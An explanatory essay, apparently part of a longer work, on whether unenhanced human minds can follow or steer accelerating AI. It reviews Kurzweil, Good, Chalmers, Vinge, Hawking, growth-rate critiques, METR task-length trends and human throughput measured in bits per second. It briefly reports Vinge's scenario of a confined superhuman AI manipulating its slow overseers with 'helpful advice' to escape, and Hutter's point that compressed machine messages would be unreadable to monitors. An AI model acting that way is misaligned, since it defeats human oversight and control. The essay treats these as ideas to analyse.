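# Can Human Brains Keep Pace with Accelerating Machine Intelligence?

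## What does it mean to keep pace, and who says people cannot?

People were asking whether human brains can keep pace with machine intelligence before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) asked whether technological progress can speed up forever, or whether it at some point outruns human thought. He answered, "With regard to unenhanced humans, clearly so." An unenhanced human is a person whose brain has no implant, genetic modification or other technical change to its abilities, which for now means nearly everyone.

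Kurzweil argued that technology speeds itself up because each generation of tools helps to make the next, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He contrasted technology with the brain, which stays as it is. He estimated that the brain has about a hundred trillion connections, each doing some 200 calculations a second, roughly ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. The brain makes up for this by running a huge number of connections at once, but it cannot add more on demand.

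He then imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One year of their work would be like a millennium. They would use some of that time to make themselves more intelligent and faster, and at a million times today's speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is right (a million hours is about 114 years), but it counts only the speed and leaves out the greater intelligence and the number of scientists. It is hard to see how it could include them, since nobody knows how much someone a thousand times more intelligent would achieve in a year.

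Kurzweil calls what follows the singularity, a supposed period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He expected this limit to apply only to the unenhanced, and thought humanity would keep pace by merging with its machines and becoming "vastly smarter". The new intelligences would serve those who declined to merge, and looking after them would take a trivial part of the available brainpower.

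### Matching, following and steering

"Keeping up" can mean several things, and Kurzweil moves quickly from one to another. In one sentence he expects progress to "rupture our ability to follow it", and in the next to "literally get out of our control", though either could happen without the other.

Matching means performing a mental task as well and as fast as the best machine. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill in her head does not match the till. Following means understanding what machines do and discover, even if one could not have done it oneself. A driver who could not have planned a route across a strange city at rush hour can still see that the navigation system's route avoids the closed bridge. Steering means setting the goals of machines and correcting them early enough to matter. A driver steers in this sense by overriding the cruise control before a sharp bend, but not by braking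 after it, even if he understands what went wrong.

Chess shows that matching a machine's performance, understanding what it does and controlling it are separate abilities. A club player has no hope of matching a good program, but she can follow many of its moves, perhaps with the help of a commentary, and she still decides whether it plays at all and when to switch it off. Understanding and control can also occur separately. A patient can stop a treatment whose chemistry he will never understand, while a passenger in a runaway lorry may understand everything that is happening and be unable to do anything about it.

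Matching is the easiest of the three to measure, and failing to match a machine does not by itself show that people cannot follow or correct it. However, a person who cannot follow a machine may not notice that it needs correcting, and a person who cannot match it may have no independent way to check its work. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly these abilities depend on each other, and whether that dependence grows as machines improve.

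### The intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that people will fall behind comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It is short:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
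4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and as the process repeated it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, an "intelligence explosion".

Step 1 defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that people cannot match, and Good adds a reason to expect the gap to widen. He says nothing here about whether people could follow such a machine, and he mentions steering it only in a proviso. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, included the proviso when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but other quotations often stop just before it. Good also believed that human survival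 depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*), and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that opponents can see which part to reject. He distinguishes AI at human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, each "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of inclination, or someone actively preventing it. The argument also assumes that intelligence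 is a single thing that can be measured and compared across very different systems. Chalmers explicitly grants this for the sake of argument, but a reader who rejects it can reject the argument on that ground alone.

Good's loop has no timetable. If each round of design took thirty years, machines would still leave people far behind in the end, and people would have plenty of time to study each new generation as it arrived. For Kurzweil's claim that people cannot think *fast* enough, something else has to be true, and Chalmers treats it separately as the "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, the next three:

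2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

There would be infinitely many doublings within four years of ordinary time. That is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit, so the doublings could stop there and still leave human brains far behind. The two explosions are logically independent, since machines could get better without getting faster, or the reverse.

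### Faster thought and better thought

Vinge made the same distinction between individual minds. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a thin data connection to masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes one minute to consider a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next. Vinge expected such a prisoner to come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free, and he concluded that locking up a superhuman machine would not work. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of thinking, which is faster than a human's but no cleverer.

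"Strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He also complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

The two kinds of advantage make it hard to keep pace in different ways. If a machine is merely faster, a patient person could in principle read and check its work, because each page is the kind a person might have written. But the machine may have acted on page 900 while the reader is on page 3, so speed alone can prevent people from steering it. A machine that thinks better may produce pages that a person cannot understand however long they study them, and then people can neither follow nor steer it, even if it works slowly.

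Speed of thought is hard to measure directly, so comparisons between brains and machines usually count information. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, so it gives three bits. In general, picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities gives log₂ *N* bits. An answer that was already expected gives almost no information. Throughput is the information a person or machine takes in or expresses per second while doing a task. Someone who presses the correct one of eight buttons twice a second, with each button equally likely to be correct, has a throughput of six bits per second.

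Bits measure how much uncertainty a message removes, not how valuable it is. A page of random digits holds more bits than a page of Euclid. Kurzweil uses the word "order" for how well information fits a purpose, and a machine with higher throughput than a person doesn't necessarily produce more order.

### From Turing to Hawking

By 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing had said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Svozil (2019) quotes the remark in *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times*, in a list of humiliations still in store for humanity. Later in the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought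 that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, he believed, such progress would bring a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed, which would also be a failure to keep pace, but a milder one than he feared.

Vinge presented his essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He used evolution to explain why progress should speed up. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. If machines ran such trials faster still, the gap between them and people would be like the one between people and other animals. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

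Vinge saw two routes to superhuman intelligence. One was artificial intelligence, a machine that is superhumanly intelligent by itself. The other, which he called intelligence amplification, was for people to become superhuman through computer networks, closer connections with their machines, or links into the brain. He suspected that amplification was easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems for humans. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed in 1993. He had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge worried that amplifying a mind shaped by millions of years of deadly competition might be worse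 than building one from scratch.

The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the claim to a much wider public in December 2014, at the launch of new software for the computer through which he spoke. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that artificial intelligence would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he said that genetic engineering might improve people, but the benefit would take about 18 years to appear, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, speed and memory would double twelve times, increasing about four-thousandfold, before the first engineered generation grew up.

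Hawking was considering biology alone, which is Kurzweil's "unenhanced" case with a little genetics added. He did not consider Vinge's amplification route, although his new software was a modest example of it. The software predicted his next word, which let him speak and write twice as fast as before. The BBC also asked Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades and did not argue that human brains could match it. He disagreed with Hawking about control, believing that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time".

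### Who says so now

Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks the problem is the connection between people and machines. In September 2026 the Chinese business news site 每经网, in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), reported an interview in which he put peak human throughput at about 100 bits per second and communication between computers at trillions. He said that even a friendly AI that wanted to serve people would find talking to them like talking to a tree. He argued that any technology that speeds up human communication would therefore improve the alignment between people and machines, meaning how well what machines do fits what people want. His argument concerns people's ability to steer machines, and it rests on a ratio of at least ten billion to one. That ratio compares slightly different quantities. Human throughput is the information a person expresses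 in a task, whereas a figure for a computer link usually describes its channel capacity, the most it could carry per second whether or not the receiver can use it. Musk also has an obvious interest, since his company makes the kind of device he says people need.

The boldest claims from the AI laboratories have come from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity had "passed the event horizon", a phrase that *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) discussed with some sympathy. He went further on a podcast on 25 July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* (Hoque) quotes the remark, along with Altman's opinion that the singularity will be "hugely positive". An expert featured in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) disagreed, as did academics at the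 University of Sydney (2026). The Sydney article uses a definition from Vinge, in which machines improve themselves so rapidly that humans can no longer predict or control the result. By that definition, Altman would be saying that he has lost control of his own product. He presumably means something looser, and the claim is also good advertising for a company that sells AI.

Others accept that people would fail to steer such machines and conclude that nobody should build them yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit once called the Singularity Institute, started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave its aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion would cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known advocates of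 an international halt. In Chalmers's terms, a halt is a deliberate defeater. Vinge argued in 1993 that each advance brings such a great economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. Those who campaign for a halt have no product to sell, but an organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has some reason to find the catastrophe likely.

Some critics object to how all these people frame the matter. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) criticizes merging as a remedy, and Altman in particular, who wrote in 2017 that people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out what a successful merge looks like. Torres asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds and who would be allowed in, and answers that the very rich would keep everyone else out, as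 they already do with gated communities and private bunkers. That is a guess about motives, though Vinge's reviewer had much the same worry.

Torres's other, more fundamental objection is that a mind uploaded to a computer would belong to a new species. It would have no body, would never age, and could share memories with other minds until the boundaries between individuals blurred, so its success would hardly count as human beings keeping pace. This objection applies more to uploading than to an implant in an otherwise ordinary head. Kurzweil had more or less conceded the facts in 2001, when he wrote that civilisation would "remain human" and that people's understanding of the word would move beyond its biological origins. He and Torres disagree mostly about whether humanity would survive such a change.

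In September 2023 Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that the label "superhuman" makes speed and accuracy at tasks the measure of a person, and so teaches people to think less of their own agency. If she is right, failing to match a machine at those tasks means about as much as losing a race to a car. She still agreed with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that they urgently need better governance.

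## Is machine capability really growing exponentially, and what follows for brains?

Kurzweil's case that people will fall behind depends on a trend continuing. If technology improves by a constant percentage every year and the brain stays as it is, the brain loses in the end, however large its lead at the start. The law of accelerating returns is his reason for expecting the improvement to go on:

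1. Each stage of evolution builds the tools for the next. Computers, for example, help engineers to design better computers.
2. The "order" of the information in the process, meaning how well it fits a purpose, therefore increases.
3. The returns, such as speed or value for money, grow exponentially: they multiply by a constant factor in each equal period.
4. Success attracts money and effort, so the growth rate itself grows.
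5. Every method eventually reaches its limit, and then a new method replaces it and growth continues.

The argument for continued exponential growth depends mostly on new methods replacing old ones, because any single method tends to follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. In an essay for the science website Edge, Kurzweil gave the example of vacuum tubes, which transistors replaced when engineers could not shrink the tubes any further and still keep the vacuum. He counted five such methods in twentieth-century computing and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

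Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The record is impressive and spans several changes of method. But Kurzweil says his law applies to all technology, and there are plain exceptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

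Kurzweil also wrote the law as a small mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. When he adds spending on computers that also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution he printed has time squared in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

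This argument depends on knowledge growing at a rate exactly proportional to its current amount. More generally, the rate could be dW/dt = kWᵖ, where *p* measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up discovery. With *p* = 1, growth is exponential. With *p* = ½, knowledge grows only as the square of time. With *p* = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. The law includes no justification for setting *p* to 1. Much of the dispute between Kurzweil and his critics is in effect about the value of *p*, though they rarely put it that way.

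### Can anyone measure order?

More order need not mean more complexity, since a simple theory may fit the facts better than the two complicated ones it replaces.

The words "fits a purpose" make order hard to measure in general. An engineer can score a jet engine by its fuel consumption, and a biologist can score an antelope's genes by how many offspring survive, but neither score can be converted into the other. Order has plausibly increased in many particular cases, but nobody can test the claim that order in general grows exponentially, because there is no unit for measuring it.

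Intelligence has the same problem. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale, because an exponential curve becomes a straight line when one plots its logarithm. Under chess's Elo system, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A program that gains 400 rating points every decade is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds.

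The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, avoids purpose altogether and measures complexity by energy. He takes the energy that flows through a system each second and divides it by the system's mass. Converted to watts per kilogram, his approximate values are:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | 1 |
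| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society, per kilogram of people | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Jet aircraft | 3,000 |

Anyone can check these numbers, unlike claims about order. They also rise at an accelerating rate over cosmic history, roughly as Kurzweil describes. Chaisson concludes that a machine takeover would be one more milestone in a long series, no more significant than the earlier ones.

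But it is hard to believe that a jet is two hundred times as complex as a brain. In Chaisson's own figures, cycling scores four times as high as playing the violin. A computer that did the same calculations on half the electricity would score lower, although most people would call it the better machine. Chaisson makes complexity measurable by leaving out what the energy achieves, which is what matters when comparing brains with machines.

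### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and the tenth at 1,024 times:

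10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

That overstates the total, since the rate is lower for most of each decade. With continuous growth, the total is the area under the curve, about 14,800 years. The same method explains his remark that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years (20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 more in half of the third), whereas with continuous growth it would take 30.

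These corrections matter much less than the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the century brings about 900 years of progress, roughly a sixteenth as much. Kurzweil based his ten-year figure on how quickly one major change of method has followed another, and people disagree about which changes count as major. In *Appendix L*, Michael Bess extends the acceleration 27 years ahead, when a doubling takes about eight hours and all the change of the twentieth century fits into one working day. He calls this a "palpable absurdity". His figures fit a doubling time that halves with every doubling, which gives hyperbolic growth. This is a harsher reading of Kurzweil than one in which the doubling time halves once a decade, but Kurzweil invites it by saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

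He also claims that minds running a million times faster would do a century's work in an hour. They would do a century of thinking in about 53 minutes, which leaves seven minutes for the research work that depends on physical processes, such as growing crops, testing drugs on patients and building particle accelerators. Thorstad gives the general rule that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. If a tenth of a century's research is spent waiting for physical processes, even infinitely fast minds would need at least ten years.

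The claim therefore holds for mathematics and for some software, where checking an idea takes only more computing. It is wrong by a large factor for most of science, unless simulations replace nearly all experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, likewise forecasts in *AI in 2030* that the physical parts of research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030.

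### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science slows down as researchers go deeper into a natural system, because they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that the software has to come from understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would succeed by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reports their comparison with a bird, where a complete diagram of its anatomy would not tell a programmer how to simulate its flight.

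According to *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused the limits of single methods with the overall trajectory across methods. This is a fair answer to the claim that one method will stall, but a weaker answer to Allen, because if understanding in general becomes harder to gain, the next method will also be harder to find.

Later developments support Kurzweil on the outcome, for a reason that neither side stressed. The builders of today's language models took the third route, training large networks on enormous amounts of text without a detailed theory of the brain. Their progress did not depend on advances in neuroscience, so the complexity brake did not stop AI, though it may well be slowing neuroscience.

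### Diminishing returns

Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but he doubts that there will be a runaway. Suppose that a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains ½ in its first redesign, ¼ in the next and ⅛ in the one after that. It can improve itself forever and never get past 2. Chalmers's speed explosion applies the same series to the time each step takes rather than to the gain in intelligence. Both could happen together, and a machine could then go through infinitely many redesigns in four years and end up only twice as intelligent as it began.

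The work needed to solve some problems also grows so fast with their size that even exponentially faster computers make slow progress. If each extra stop on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best route, a computer that doubles in speed every year can handle only one more stop each year. Walsh concedes that this argument applies mostly to worst cases, and that good approximations are usually enough.

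He put more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at improving one's own ability. He wrote that deep learning had learned to recognise speech, but that improving deep learning itself still took human effort. This was true in 2016 but no longer is, because AI systems now carry out some AI research. In *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), they chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

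Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumed growth rates. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, much as fishing gets harder in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold. He argues that intelligent machines would face the same problem, because it comes from a shortage of easy ideas rather than from the researchers' lack of ability.

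Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about eleven billion by 2100.

Perhaps his most telling point is that machine performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. Part of this pattern comes from the scale used, since performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating. The rest is evidence that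 each additional calculation improves performance less than the one before.

The usual reply is that effort can grow too. Chip density kept doubling despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity because companies spent more, and AI researchers are far easier to copy than human ones. Growth rates have also jumped before. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. These replies make a period of rapid growth believable, but they don't provide the reason Thorstad asks for to expect it to last until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. Machines would need much less growth than that, however, to leave unenhanced people behind.

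### More thinking and better forecasts

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn (2020) argues that intelligence exists to predict and plan for the future, and that even a vast increase in intelligence would improve predictions only slightly because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Guinn's example is an object whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. If the first measurement is wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after about 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends the forecast to 74 seconds.

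The numbers follow from how errors multiply. In this system an error grows by about three-quarters every second on average, so it takes 25 seconds to grow a millionfold. Each millionfold improvement in accuracy therefore extends the forecast by only 25 seconds. Many real systems behave similarly, including the weather. Some researchers put the limit of local weather forecasts at about 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

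Guinn used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to test planning. Once the program was examining about half a million positions per move, doubling that number changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't follow that superintelligent machines would be only "marginally better" than people. A cyclist doesn't need to forecast her bicycle's wobble a minute ahead, because she corrects it many times a minute. A faster machine can measure and correct more often, so it may even have an advantage in chaotic systems. Proving a theorem or finding a fault in a program doesn't require forecasting a chaotic system. Guinn also concedes that small advantages decide contests. A player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games. Someone who loses two games in three to a machine is not matching it, even if most of their moves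 are the same.

### What the measurements show now

Since 2025 there has been a measure of the kind Thorstad said was missing, one that relates to useful work and rises exponentially. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of nearly two hours. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours.

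The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks, gave the same 196-day doubling time for the whole period, but only about 131 days for models since 2023. A commentary on the update, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts only a month old already seemed much too conservative.

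The measurement becomes less certain as the models improve. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longer tasks in the new set and estimated the times for the rest. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks.

Prices have fallen even faster. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, much faster than the average. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer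 fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. It also cites falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year in the prices companies charge, depending on the level of performance.

These figures show that machine capability is growing exponentially on some useful measures. But the inputs are growing exponentially too, so the figures do not show that capability would keep growing this way by itself. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, where it had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year, which no company could easily raise. Kurzweil's fourth premise, that success attracts resources, has held up well so far, but it has the nearest limit of his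 premises. Once spending grows more slowly, capability will too, unless machines do enough of the research to compensate.

### A speed explosion from inside and outside

Even a real explosion would look different to different observers. Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, where faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally. The inhabitants would notice nothing. If everything ran a thousand times faster, a simulated kettle would still boil in three minutes by a simulated clock. The inhabitants could detect the change only by observing the real world, where people would seem to have almost stopped.

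Those people would see the opposite. A year in the simulation would take less than nine hours, and a recording of one real day would take almost three years to watch at a comfortable speed. Hutter expects outsiders to keep up with such recordings for a while, but to fall further behind until they can monitor only crude averages. He adds that efficient minds compress their messages, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

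Whether machine progress is "too fast to follow" depends on the observer's speed as well as the machines'. Kurzweil hopes that enhanced people will keep pace, in effect by becoming insiders. Hutter thinks this can work only up to a point, because an augmented brain grows only in its artificial part, which eventually makes the biological part superfluous.

Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, they have more time to think between one new fact and the next. They would probably make better decisions, but limited information may restrict how much better. If intelligence has a ceiling, as it does in noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play, machines that reached it could differ only in speed and knowledge. People not far below the ceiling could still understand a slowed-down recording of them. Hutter doubts that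 humans are that close, though he cannot rule it out.

### When growth overtakes a fixed brain

An exponential curve has no point at which it suddenly becomes steep, because every stretch looks the same once the scale is adjusted. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepts that his singularity is not a point of infinity and compares it to the horizon around a black hole, beyond which an outside observer finds it difficult to see. The position of that horizon depends on the observer. Putting a date on it requires choosing a human capacity and a machine capacity to compare.

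With exponential growth, an error in the human figure matters surprisingly little. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. By his reckoning, an error of a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years. The choice of what to measure matters far more, as the time each quantity takes to grow (or, for costs, to fall) a thousandfold makes clear:

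| Measure | Change per year | Time for a thousandfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's overall rate of progress | 1.07× | 100 years |
| Transistors on a chip, doubling every two years | 1.4× | 20 years |
| Cost of a correct answer, slower of the two mathematics tests | 3.2× | 5.9 years |
| METR task length, trend since 2019 | 3.6× | 5.4 years |
| METR task length, trend since 2023 | 6.9× | 3.6 years |
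| Cost of a given benchmark score, Epoch AI | 13× | 2.7 years |

Even linear growth will overtake a fixed capacity if it continues, as it did in chess. Growth that levels off below the human level will not, and Walsh's self-improving machine would be an example if its ceiling of 2 is below what a person can do. Transistor counts may already be levelling off. According to Thorstad, many forecasters expect their regular doubling to end this decade, and most of the others think it has ended. But METR's task lengths have grown faster since 2023 than before. If they keep growing, machines will overtake a person whose abilities stay the same on that measure, if they haven't already.

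How much this affects people's ability to follow and steer machines also depends on the measure. If the price falls 13-fold in a year and the budget stays the same, a supervisor who reads no faster than before has thirteen times as much work to check, even though no single machine has become cleverer or harder to understand.

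## How fast do people take in information and act on it?

A supervisor checking the work of machines can read only so fast, and psychologists have measured limits of this kind since the early 1950s. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology converted many of these measurements into bits per second. They concluded that human throughput is about 10 bits per second, whether the person is typing, playing a video game or memorising a pack of cards. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister wanted some basic numbers about the brain for an introductory class and found that nobody had calculated its throughput.

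### The typist, the cube and the cards

An expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and one bit to a character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

One bit per character is a reasonable estimate because English is easy to predict. After "the manuscri", hardly anyone needs to see the next two letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, and the typist would reach 47 bits per second. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a normal range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, which would put the typist at 10 to 15 bits per second. Typists clearly rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

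Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister also explains the result by noting that a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, so it takes ten yes/no questions to find out which. Most people are slower. The 168,000 volunteers who provided the typing data averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

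Perhaps the typist's fingers are the problem. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in the information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, spent about 5.5 of those seconds looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so picking out the right one takes 65 bits:

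65 bits ÷ 5.5 s = 11.8 bits/s

Cherry's hands had little to do while he was looking, yet his rate was barely higher than the typist's.

The cube solver had to remember the cube for only a few seconds, so Zheng and Meister also looked at memory contests. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so each order holds about 226 bits of information. The 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second, and had to wait until five minutes after first seeing the pack to begin recalling it. In another contest, the record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

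Zheng and Meister list these activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
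| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range as about 5 to 20 bits per second. The last three rows are well above that, partly because researchers count bits differently. The figure of 39 for speech includes much of the redundancy that the typing calculation removes. At one bit per character, English narration at a comfortable 160 words a minute comes to only 13 bits per second.

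The reading figure assumes a quick reader, whose eyes stop four or five times a second and take in seven to nine letters each time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second.

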